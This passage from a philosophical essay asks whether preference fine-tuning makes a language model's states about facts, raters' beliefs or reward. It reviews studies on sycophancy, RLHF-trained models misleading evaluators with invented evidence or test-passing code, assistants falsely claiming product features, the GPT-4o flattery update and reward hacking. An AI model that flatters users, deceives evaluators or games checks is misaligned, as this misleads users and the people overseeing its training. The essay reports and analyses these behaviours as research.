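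The definition of a component's function makes malfunction harder to explain than the abstract suggests. A component has a function if it contributes to the system's task in a certain way, but a component that never works makes no such contribution. Larry Wright's definition of function had the same problem with a damaged gland. The deployment account can explain an occasional error by a state that usually tracks capitals, because that state makes a characteristic contribution, but it has more difficulty with a state that has been defective from the start. On a historical account, such a state could still have a function if it descended from one that training kept because it tracked capitals.

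Both kinds of function may also help explain a model's behavior. A researcher who knows what people want from a model can identify which outcomes count as failures. Knowing what training rewarded helps predict when those failures will occur, especially where this differed from what people want. If training strengthened a state because its outputs pleased raters, that history may explain why the model flatters a user who asked for facts. The two kinds of function could therefore serve different purposes, so calling only one of them the source of content needs a further argument.

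Deployment functions solve the problem of the accidental duplicate. Once someone deploys the duplicate to answer factual questions, the states that help it do so acquire functions without further training. The same is true of a model that has only been pre-trained. Anyone who accepts deployment functions can therefore still conclude that a model's states represent the world, but loses the reason for thinking that they do so because of preference fine-tuning. The decision to deploy the model would set its task, and fine-tuning would make the model better at it.

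It's less clear that such states would have meaning independently of readers. Another comment on *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two ideas that philosophers often confuse. Original intentionality is aboutness that wasn't caused by any other intentionality. Intrinsic intentionality is aboutness that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A chatbot's states could have intrinsic intentionality without original intentionality. The developers' intention to build an accurate chatbot would help give the states their content, but once the task was fixed, whether a given state tracked capitals would depend on facts about that state. A user could then misread the answer without changing what it referred to. This is compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's definition of intrinsic meaning.

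Functions that come only from use are more doubtful. People use a chatbot to answer questions mainly by reading its outputs as answers. If this alone gave its states a function, their meaning would depend on interpretation, as it does for the ants' trail in the sand. The content could also change between users. Suppose one user wants facts and another wants dialogue for an ignorant schoolboy, and both send the same model the same prompt and receive "Sydney". The state behind the word would have failed only for the first user's purpose. The case for intrinsic meaning is stronger if the function comes from what designers and deployers intended, because those intentions can fix the task before any reader sees an answer.

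## Deciding whether the function concerns facts, raters' beliefs or reward

If fine-tuning has given the state behind "Canberra" a function, that function could be to track which city is Australia's capital, which city raters believe is the capital, or which answer earns more reward. The three usually coincide, because most raters know the capital and the answers they prefer earn the reward. But when raters are wrong, whether the state has failed depends on which of these functions it has.

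### The challenge from raters' beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that fine-tuning redirects a language model's representation "toward human beliefs", which people express in texts and in their annotations of the model's outputs. Its abstract says that language models face serious and neglected difficulties in meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history, and concludes that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, that is, which words tend to appear together.

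The abstract doesn't give the steps of the argument about fine-tuning, but they are easy to reconstruct. The update depends on the rater's label, and the label depends on what she believes. Her label would stay the same if Australia moved its capital without her noticing, but it would change if she changed her mind while the capital stayed where it was.

This conflicts with Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), who wrote that learning in RLHF is "partly driven by the degree to which the generated outputs match reality", and that this gives the model the function of producing factually correct statements. Grindrod is more careful in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, writing that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce outputs "labelled as true". Williams holds that RLHF selects against false or otherwise inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. That is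 right when the rater spots the falsehood, but if she believes it too, training selects for the false answer.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that developers train models to predict tokens at every stage, so even after fine-tuning, any implicit beliefs a model had would be about statistical correlations between tokens in its training data, and that human feedback only helps to determine the "correct" completion. This describes training on written answers fairly well, but it fits preference fine-tuning badly. "Canberra" and "Sydney" could be equally common continuations of a sentence, and the rater would still prefer one of them. A state that tracked only how often the words occur together wouldn't help the model choose between them. Any new function that a state gets from preference fine-tuning therefore has to involve human judgment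 somehow.

### A thousand comparisons

Because the labels come from raters, they can match the raters' beliefs better than they match the facts. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 comparisons between a true answer and a false one, and the raters prefer the false answer in 100 of them because they believe it is true. A state inside the model that tracks the facts would match 900 labels, while a state that tracks the raters' beliefs would match all 1,000.

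Suppose the developers instead take the labels from a checked source that is wrong about 10 other items. The state that tracks the facts matches 990 labels. The state that tracks the raters' beliefs differs from the labels on the 100 items the raters get wrong and the 10 the source gets wrong, so it matches 890.

| Origin of the labels | Matches for the state that tracks the facts | Matches for the state that tracks raters' beliefs |
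|---|---|---|
| Raters | 900 | 1,000 |
| Checked source | 990 | 890 |

In the toy version of DPO described earlier, the first training step changes a signal's strength by half the difference between the share of pairs it gets right and the share it gets wrong. With the raters' labels, the fact signal gains 0.4 and the belief signal gains 0.5. With the checked labels, the fact signal gains 0.49 and the belief signal gains 0.39.

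Longer training increases the difference. If these are the only two signals and the labels come from raters, the fact signal levels off at a strength of about 1.1, because strengthening it further would do more harm on the 100 mistaken pairs than good on the other 900. The belief signal keeps growing. With the checked labels, the fact signal keeps growing, while the belief signal strengthens at first and later weakens.

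The same model, questions and training method can therefore favour different states, depending on who or what supplied the labels. We can't tell which state the training favoured if we know only that developers tuned the model on preferences for accurate answers.

The example also assumes that something in the model can predict the raters' mistakes. This is plausible for a common misconception such as the one about Sydney, because people who hold it also write it down, and the model may have learned it from their texts. But suppose the 100 errors came from tired raters who clicked the wrong button. Nothing about the questions would predict those slips, so a state could match all 1,000 labels only by memorizing them, which wouldn't help with new comparisons. The state that tracks the facts would then be the best general guide to the labels, even though it matches only 900 of them. The ICML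 paper's conclusion is therefore strongest where raters share a mistake.

### Near and distant causes

Counting how often a state matches the facts, the raters' beliefs or the reward cannot settle which of them it is about. The fact about Australia affects the model's parameters through the rater's belief, her label and, in RLHF, the reward model's score. Causes closer to the update tend to match the state better. Suppose the reward model agrees with the raters in 950 of the 1,000 comparisons. A state that tracked the raters' beliefs would match the reward model's rankings 950 times, while a state that tracked the reward model's scores would match all 1,000. If a better match were enough to make the state about beliefs rather than facts, it would also be enough to make it about reward rather than beliefs.

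There is a good reason not to define a state's function as raising the reward. Training keeps the state behind "Canberra" because it raised the reward, but it keeps a state that helps with questions about radiators for the same reason, so reward can't explain how the two differ. Similarly, every organ that selection favoured helped animals reproduce, but the heart did so by pumping blood. To identify the function of a state in a language model, we need to know how it raised the reward.

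Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models represent the world, but they also raise the worry that training puts no direct pressure on models to represent the world or the truth. They describe training as teaching models to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear". Indirect pressure is enough if a state helps the model please people by tracking the facts.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, gives an answer between beliefs and reward. He treats a language model as something like a scientific model or a city map, which people use to learn about something else. He concludes that it represents a class of "appropriate" linguistic productions. Its makers construct this class, partly by training the language model to satisfy a reward model that predicts human evaluations. This could be true of the language model as a whole without being true of each state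 inside it, just as a city map represents a city while a symbol on it can stand for a single metro station. Appropriateness, like reward, is too general to explain why training kept one state for questions about capitals and another for questions about radiators.

That leaves facts and beliefs, and animal signals seem to favour facts, the more distant cause. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* discusses monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. On his account, the listeners' behaviour determines what each call represents. A call is true when that behaviour would help the listeners survive. Running into a tree helps if there is a leopard, whatever the caller believes, but not if the caller has mistaken a shadow for one. The call is therefore about leopards, even if it correlates more closely with the caller's beliefs.

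The same reasoning gives a less welcome result for language models. The network's later layers use the state to raise the probability of "Canberra". During training, this succeeded whenever the rater preferred that answer. If the rater was mistaken, matching her mistake worked as well as matching the truth would have with a better-informed rater. A leopard can affect a monkey directly, by eating it, but which city is Australia's capital could affect the update only through somebody's belief. This is the best reason to accept the ICML paper's conclusion, and it comes from a kind of theory that usually supports distant contents.

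Defenders of the argument can reply that raters' beliefs usually track the facts, and not by accident. Suppose one state helped with thousands of comparisons that hundreds of raters judged. Saying that the state matched their beliefs doesn't explain why so many people's beliefs agreed. The obvious explanation is that they had all learned the same facts. A state that tracks those facts can match the beliefs of raters who have never met, and will keep working when new raters replace them.

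*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) offers some support for this reply. It argues that because tracking truth is useful in many contexts, we should take seriously the hypothesis that language models represent whether certain sentences are true. Representing truth could help a model with many topics at once, whereas predicting raters' beliefs exactly would also require information about their particular mistakes. But this usefulness only makes the hypothesis plausible, since tracking what people think is true would often be just as useful.

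The reply accounts well for the 900 comparisons the raters got right, but less well for the 100 they got wrong. A theory of function can allow for past failures, since the frog's ancestors sometimes snapped at things that weren't food. But those failures brought the frogs no benefit, whereas training rewards a model for repeating a rater's mistake. So it is hard to say that a state failed at its function each time it matched a mistaken label.

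Developers could make reward depend on the facts independently of what any one rater believes. They might test raters on questions with known answers and drop those who do badly, or correct labels when they find mistakes. Matching a rater's false belief would then no longer reliably increase reward. The people who check the labels can also be wrong, but a mistake would remain only if they made the same error as the rater. The more thorough and independent the checks are, the stronger the case that the state has the function of tracking facts.

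Richer training data would not remove the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything millions of people sense and do from birth. Engineers train a network on the recordings to predict what comes next. Its internal states would link words to sights, sounds and movements, but its success would depend on matching the recordings. If a recording included a mirage, the network would succeed by predicting the appearance of water where there was none. They use the case to distinguish rich sensory connections from reference. The case also shows that the choice between near and distant contents can arise without text or raters.

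### If the state is about beliefs

Even if the ICML paper is right about fine-tuning, the model's states may still be about more than language. The vector grounding problem is whether a model's internal states represent anything outside patterns in language. A rater's belief about Australia is outside those patterns, since it isn't a string of words and she would hold it even if she never wrote it down. A function of tracking her belief is therefore world-involving. A state that tracked it would refer to something in the world, but not to what the model's words name.

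If the function concerns raters' beliefs, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would mean something like "Raters take Canberra to be the capital of Australia". If all the raters believed that Sydney was the capital, the internal state that produces "Sydney" would be performing its function correctly, although the sentence a user reads would be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière could then no longer explain that hallucination as a misrepresentation of Australia.

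The city's name might still refer, since the sentence "Raters take Canberra to be the capital" mentions Canberra. But a state can track people's choices without being about the things they choose. A clerk without a list of candidates could count the ticks in each numbered box on the ballot papers. The count would record how people voted, but nobody could tell from it how a particular candidate did without the list. If a model's state tracked raters' beliefs in this way, something else would have to connect it to Canberra.

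Good answers can't show which content a state has, because a model that matched the beliefs of well-informed people would also do very well on a geography quiz. The ICML paper's abstract similarly argues that a system can be competent in matters concerning the world without having states directed at the world, at least where the competence is understanding.

### Feedback that people can change

A broader objection is that people can change the training corpus and the ratings at will, so nothing guarantees that a model's outputs stay connected to the facts. Some philosophers would give up that connection altogether. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, hold that truth in language models is relative to the training data. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains meaning through the norms and inferences that language users share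 instead of starting from representation. For language models they propose a consensus theory of truth, in which truth depends on agreement among people, and they treat RLHF as one of the mechanisms behind it.

Developers change the data. Ruyant describes how they remove duplicated paragraphs, texts with blacklisted words and texts that a program rates as low in quality because they don't resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Ratings are just as easy to change, since a developer could instruct raters to prefer "Sydney".

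A model's functions depend on the labels it was actually trained on, so the fact that someone could have changed the feedback doesn't show that the model lacks a link to the world. Similarly, when an experimenter feeds a rat for pressing the left lever, the rat's learning depends on which lever actually brought food, even though the experimenter could have chosen the other one. Some changes to the feedback may even strengthen the model's link to the facts, as filtering out unreliable texts might.

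The objection does show that the link depends on how people produce the feedback, which may vary by topic. Suppose a company tells its raters to check answers about capitals against an atlas, but to prefer the company's own account of a disputed border. Training could then give some states the function of tracking capitals and others the function of tracking the company's position. Calling the whole model "grounded" would hide this difference.

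A consensus theory of truth would also remove the distinction between facts and shared beliefs. If truth for a language model were whatever people agreed on, raters who all agreed could not be wrong. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard, so they wrongly agree that it is Warsaw. Someone who asks a model for Poland's capital wants to know the actual capital, so an answer that only had to match the consensus would not address their question.

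### Contents that match no human concept

The state might also be about something people have no word for, a possibility Coelho Mollo and Millière raise in their Brains Blog post. Training might favour states that track whatever features of the world matter for prediction, reward or control, and those features needn't match the categories people use.

Suppose that, in the thousand comparisons, a state matches the raters' beliefs in 50 of their 100 mistakes, the ones that reflect the most widespread misconceptions, and matches the facts everywhere else. It then matches the facts 950 times and the raters' beliefs 950 times. It could be about the facts and wrong in 50 cases, or about the raters' beliefs and wrong in a different 50. It could also be about roughly what a fairly well-informed person would say, and never wrong.

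Kryszak, commenting on the post, compares the idea to Donald Hoffman's interface theory of perception. Hoffman holds that evolution shaped perception to guide useful behaviour, not to show the world as it is, much as icons on a computer screen help people use the machine without resembling its circuits. A state shaped by reward during training could likewise be useful without corresponding neatly to any fact that people would name.

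This possibility needs limits, because we can always define some feature that a state tracks perfectly. If that were enough to fix the state's content, no state would ever misrepresent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks must explain error and help to predict what happens when researchers intervene on a state. An explanation that gives a state an unfamiliar content should meet the same standard. If the state is about what a fairly well-informed person would say, it should begin to follow a misconception once further training data show that well-informed people have adopted it, whereas a state that tracks the facts should not.

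Experiments on the finished model can help identify the pattern a state follows, but they can't determine on their own which pattern it is *supposed* to follow. Williams's proposed experiment, for example, would measure a tuned model's success by the accuracy of its answers, which assumes that the model's task is to give true answers rather than to match its raters. To justify that assumption, researchers would need to know how the raters made their choices, how often they were wrong and whether anyone corrected them.

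## Testing what preference fine-tuning rewards in practice

Whether preference fine-tuning favours states that track facts depends on where the preferences come from. Some researchers replaced the raters with an encyclopaedia or a program, while others kept the raters and measured how often they approved of wrong answers. They wanted to make models more accurate or find out how training leads models to mislead people, not to test theories of content, so their results bear on reference only through what can be learned from them about the reward.

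### Preferences checked against Wikipedia

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to the Canberra example in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They applied DPO to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2 without collecting human preferences. The models wrote short biographies of well-known people and answered questions about medical conditions.

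To build the biography pairs, Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 split each one into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and a smaller model checked whether Wikipedia supported each claim. A biography's score was the share of its claims that passed. Whenever two biographies of the same person had different scores, the higher-scoring one became the preferred response, so one person could yield up to 45 pairs. The test used 59 people who had not appeared in training.

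Tian and colleagues built a second set of preferences without an outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. The score measured the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest matching group, so 16 matching answers out of 20 gave 0.8.

The table below shows the results for Llama-2, with counts averaged per response. The first row is a version trained only to imitate sample responses, and the last is Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had tuned on ordinary human preferences.

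| Version of Llama-2 | Biographies: correct and wrong claims | Share correct | Medical answers: correct and wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 and 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 and 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Preferences from Wikipedia | 17.1 and 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 and 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Preferences from confidence | 11.3 and 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 and 4.8 | 70.4% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 and 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 and 5.5 | 63.6% |

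The same Wikipedia-based program that produced the first set of preferences also scored the test, so the model might have learned to score well with the program without becoming more accurate. To check, Tian and colleagues paid people to count the errors in Llama-1's responses. By their count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. But they worked from a particular Wikipedia article, so their counts can't distinguish getting the facts right from agreeing with Wikipedia.

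The Wikipedia preferences are a real example of labels made by checking against a source. They depend on what editors have written and whether the checking model reads it correctly, not on any rater's beliefs.

It is harder to say which states the training strengthened. The model improved on people it had not been tuned on, so memorized corrections about particular people can't explain the gain. Training may have strengthened states that carry information such as a person's profession, which would help with any biography. It may also have strengthened a general tendency to leave out doubtful claims. Leaving out claims can't fully explain the gain in the Wikipedia-tuned Llama-2, which made about five more correct claims per biography than before. But nobody looked inside the model to find out what else had changed.

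### More accurate answers without an outside standard

The confidence-based preferences also made the models more accurate, although the preference labels did not depend on the facts. Suppose one response says Australia's capital is Canberra and another says it is Sydney. GPT-3.5 would turn both claims into the same question. If Llama-1 answered "Canberra" 16 times out of 20, both claims would score about 0.8, because the score depends only on how consistent the answers are, not on whether the claim matches them. The scores would be the same if Llama-1 had answered "Sydney" 16 times.

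The method works because a model tends to answer more consistently when it is right. A response that keeps to claims the model makes consistently gets a higher score and usually contains fewer errors. In Llama-2's biographies, the number of correct claims fell slightly while wrong claims fell by more than half, as one would expect if the model had mostly learned to omit claims.

The two sets of preferences bear very differently on Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. If the facts changed and Wikipedia's editors noticed, only the Wikipedia labels would change. The facts influenced the other set earlier, during pre-training, which made the model's confidence a fair guide to its accuracy. Fine-tuning on that set then rewarded confidence. A state strengthened by that reward would more plausibly have the function of tracking how sure the model is. So a gain in accuracy after preference fine-tuning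 does not show that the tuning selected anything for tracking facts.

### Raters who like agreement

Most preference data come from people who simply choose the response they like better. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined what such choices reward. Sycophancy here means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user's mistake. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices, using the formula

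probability of preferring A to B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and each α is that feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response the raters chose. Responses that GPT-4 judged more truthful were also more likely to win, though its judgment is weaker evidence of truth than a check against a source. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the raters favored both truthfulness and agreement, along with many other features.

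In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested preferences between responses that were true and responses that agreed with the user. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, one response corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, which Claude 2 had rated more likely to be true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 followed a similar pattern, and scored the persuasive falsehood higher in 45% of the hardest cases. When the correction came without an explanation, the falsehood scored higher 95% of the time.

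The falsehoods were unusually persuasive, because Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The percentages therefore don't measure how often ordinary preference data reward an error. But they support the idea that the function of a state may vary by topic. Raters' choices favour the truth on topics where they can recognize a good explanation, but do so less reliably on topics they know little about.

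*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) complicates the finding about agreement by considering whether the user's claim was valid. It examines three sets of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Raters may therefore prefer agreement partly because they prefer correct answers and users are often right.

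A state that helps a model agree with its user also differs from one that tracks raters' beliefs about Australia's capital, because the user's opinion is usually in the prompt and the state only has to carry information about what the user wrote. In Sharma and colleagues' second experiment, the rater was not the user and might not have shared the misconception. If training rewarded agreement in such cases, it would favour states that are about neither the capital nor the rater's view of it.

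### Where sycophancy comes from

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference fine-tuning makes models sycophantic, as many researchers have assumed. They studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, how often it adopts a user's stated opinion, and how far it protects a user's self-image when giving advice.

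Three models and three tests give nine comparisons. The score rose during preference fine-tuning in four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and fell or stayed the same in the other five. For example, the rate at which Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers fell from 59.0% after pre-training to 50.9% after instruction tuning and 45.1% after preference fine-tuning. In all nine comparisons, the score before preference fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after it.

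Two of the three models were fine-tuned with DPO and the third with a related method, so the results don't directly cover RLHF with a separate reward model. They do weaken one possible objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière, that a chatbot's sycophancy shows preference fine-tuning gave its states the function of winning approval. The states that produce the flattery may have existed before fine-tuning, which may even have reduced their influence. Defenders have the same problem if they cite a chatbot's accurate answers, because the preferences may have contributed little to those too.

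### When raters cannot check the answer

Raters often have only a few minutes to judge a long answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how their judgment changes after a model has been through RLHF. In one task, a version of Llama-2 read passages of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model wrote programs to solve set problems. They trained the Llama-2 model with two rewards, one learned from judgments of answers to this kind of reading question and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

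The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. In every setting, the evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were correct hardly more often than before.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
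|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators tended to try.

A flaw in the experiment weakens the apparent conclusion that training strengthened whatever made answers persuasive. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The language model received only the first few hundred tokens, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues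 reran the original set-up with the general reward, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned to do little better than guess. They reran only this one setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so we don't know how often the improved model would have misled people.

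We can learn more about reference by comparing the two experiments than from either alone. In the original set-up, the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it could not have rewarded a state for tracking events in the story. With the full passage, a reward learned from ordinary human preferences favoured correct answers, even though nobody had trained it specifically on correctness. Training can therefore select for accuracy only if both the model and the reward model have the relevant information. But a model could succeed by tracking only the content of the passage, so the result leaves open whether training would favour a state about anything beyond the prompt.

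### Training for satisfaction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied models tuned to satisfy customers. They use "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech that is indifferent to truth. In their main experiment, an assistant helps a user shop for products such as televisions. The user wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but can see only the price. The assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, told that it lacks the feature, or not told either way. Each of these three conditions had 1,200 scenarios.

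Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B generated a claim that the product had the feature in 87.5% of the cases where it did, 20.9% of the cases where the model's information didn't settle the question, and 11.8% of the cases where the product lacked it. After RLHF, the figures were 97.8%, 84.5% and 67.9%. Satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of responses received the top rating.

Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the feature, and treated the probability p of the answer "true" as the model's belief. They compared this with y, which is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

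1 − |correlation between p and y|.

A model that always reports what it believes has an index near 0. So does one that always reports the opposite, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. An index near 1 means that the model's claims are almost unrelated to its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, without becoming much more confused about the products.

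If they are right, a state that carries information about the feature can survive fine-tuning for some reason other than its use in making true claims. The reward favoured a positive answer in all three kinds of scenario, so the state was of little use for most claims. Still, the claims depended partly on the facts, since the models made a positive claim less often when the feature was missing than when it was present. It is also uncertain how well multiple-choice answers measure belief, because they too are outputs of the model. The assistant's information about the product came from its prompt, so the experiment tests whether a model reports a text faithfully, not whether it tracks actual televisions.

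The tuned models came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, *RLHS* (2025), which also tried a remedy. Evaluators learned the simulated consequences of following the assistant's advice before rating it. A buyer might find out, for example, that the television lacks 8K resolution. In simulations and experiments with people, this led to advice that served users better than ordinary RLHF did, while satisfaction stayed high. A false claim can lower the reward even if the evaluator believed it at first, so whether the television actually has the feature affects the update. This is closer to the feedback a frog gets from swallowing a fly or a pellet, although the researchers have to simulate the consequences.

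### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

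OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.4 for how much users like it, while a flattering wrong answer scores 0 and 0.9. If both scores have a weight of 0.5, the correct answer wins by 0.70 to 0.45. If correctness has a weight of 0.3 and liking 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 0.63 to 0.58.

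OpenAI also says that before the release, its own tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy at the time and released the update.

The episode gives some support to the idea that preference fine-tuning can reward accuracy, since OpenAI lists correctness as one of its signals. It also confirms that approval can work against that signal in a deployed product. But OpenAI published no weights or measurements and called its diagnosis an early assessment. We can't tell from its account which states in GPT-4o gained their influence from rewards for correctness and which from rewards for approval, or even how OpenAI judges whether an answer is correct.

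### Answers that a program checks

Developers can also leave people's approval out of the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, runs the code the model has written, or checks a mathematical proof. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, so a persuasive style does not increase the reward.

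Such a reward is only as good as the check it relies on. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, each problem had 34 tests on average, but the model received its reward for passing just the two simplest. They chose this rule to imitate their evaluators, who usually tried only a few easy cases. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test rule (0.59) than with full correctness (0.49), and almost as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). A state that helped the model handle easy inputs could therefore lead to the full reward whether or not the program worked in general.

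Wen and colleagues also trained models on full correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed every test and a reading answer only if it was right. The outputs became more accurate and misled evaluators much less than those of models trained on the imperfect rewards. But on the reading task, the arguments the model gave for its answers were generally unconvincing, because the reward depended only on the choice of answer. Even a perfect check sets a standard of success only for what it checks, so if the states behind the model's answers acquired a function from this training, the states behind its explanations may not have.

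When a checker has a flaw, training can strengthen whatever exploits it. A program may pass a set of tests without solving the problem, and a model may prove a formal statement that is easier than the intended theorem. This also happens outside small experiments. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, discuss a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to exploit the rewards in the company's production training environments also began to misbehave more broadly. If training keeps a state because it helps exploit a checker, that state has the function of tracking something about the checker, much as a flattering model's state may track something about the user.

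Rewarding checked answers does not necessarily make a model less deferential either. In Yang and colleagues' study, OLMo 3 was trained with verifiable rewards after preference fine-tuning. During that stage, the rate at which it adopted users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, and the rate at which it gave up correct answers rose from 63.8% to 67.9%. Tülu 3, which had a similar final stage, changed by less than two percentage points on both tests. If a checker scores only a model's first answer, the reward does not train the model to stand by that answer when a user objects.

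The main advantage of such training for the dispute over facts and beliefs is that a rater's mistaken opinion can't affect the score. But the checks that depend least on human opinion cover subjects like programs and proofs, not geography. Whether a program sorts a list correctly depends on what happens when a computer runs it, and whether a proof is valid depends on the rules of a formal system. A checker can mark "Canberra" as the correct capital of Australia only by comparing it with an answer key that somebody compiled and may have got wrong. The internal states selected by checks on programs and proofs may well be about programs and proofs, but that doesn't show that other states are about cities.

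## Separating the effect of fine-tuning from that of pre-training

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod objects that preference fine-tuning is too marginal to give a model's words meaning. He points out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, improved on the best results in a range of language tasks without any fine-tuning, even compared with older models that had been fine-tuned. He argues that people ask whether models mean anything because the models are impressive, and that fine-tuning did not make them impressive. He does not claim that meaning requires a certain level of performance.

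Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that reference and impressive performance are separate matters. Their reply works because the reason for asking a question need not be part of the answer. A painting's beauty may lead someone to wonder whether it is a Vermeer, but the answer depends on who painted it.

Grindrod's example raises a harder problem, though. If GPT-3 could answer questions about capitals before fine-tuning, it presumably had internal states that carried information about capitals. Fine-tuning may have given those states a new function or only put them to use.

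### New function or new use

On a selected-effects view, fine-tuning gives a state a new function only if the state's contribution to accurate answers helps explain why the state persists or why it has its current influence.

Suppose tuning leaves the state unchanged but alters how strongly later layers respond to it. On Millikan's theory, this could change what the state represents, because content depends on what the receiver needs in order to succeed. On Neander's theory, the content would stay the same, because the earlier layers that produce the state still respond to the same things.

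The training method matters too. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability p and "Sydney" otherwise, and that the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. In RLHF, leaving aside the KL penalty, the average push on the log-odds of Canberra, log(p/(1 − p)), is proportional to

p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly, is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A model that is almost certain to answer correctly nearly always earns the same reward, so training has little difference in reward to learn from. DPO instead compares the tuned model with a frozen copy of the original. With β at 0.1, the push on the log-odds starts at 0.05 whether the original gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

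DPO can strengthen the states behind facts that a model already had right. RLHF mostly strengthens the states behind answers that the model gets right only some of the time, and affects the states behind other answers only if the model starts getting those answers wrong. The claim that tuning gave a state a new function is easier to defend if the tuning was DPO, or if the base model (the model before fine-tuning) was unsure of the fact.

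### Why predicting text might be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can give a network's internal states world-involving functions in limited domains, which would make the problem less pressing. There are many more ways to describe the world than there are states of the world to describe. If the capitals of 190 countries appear in 500 forms of sentence, for example, a network that memorized every combination would have to store 95,000 sentences, while one that stored each capital and each form once would need only 690 items. They conclude that, because a network has limited capacity, training puts strong pressure on it to develop states that track what the sentences have in common.

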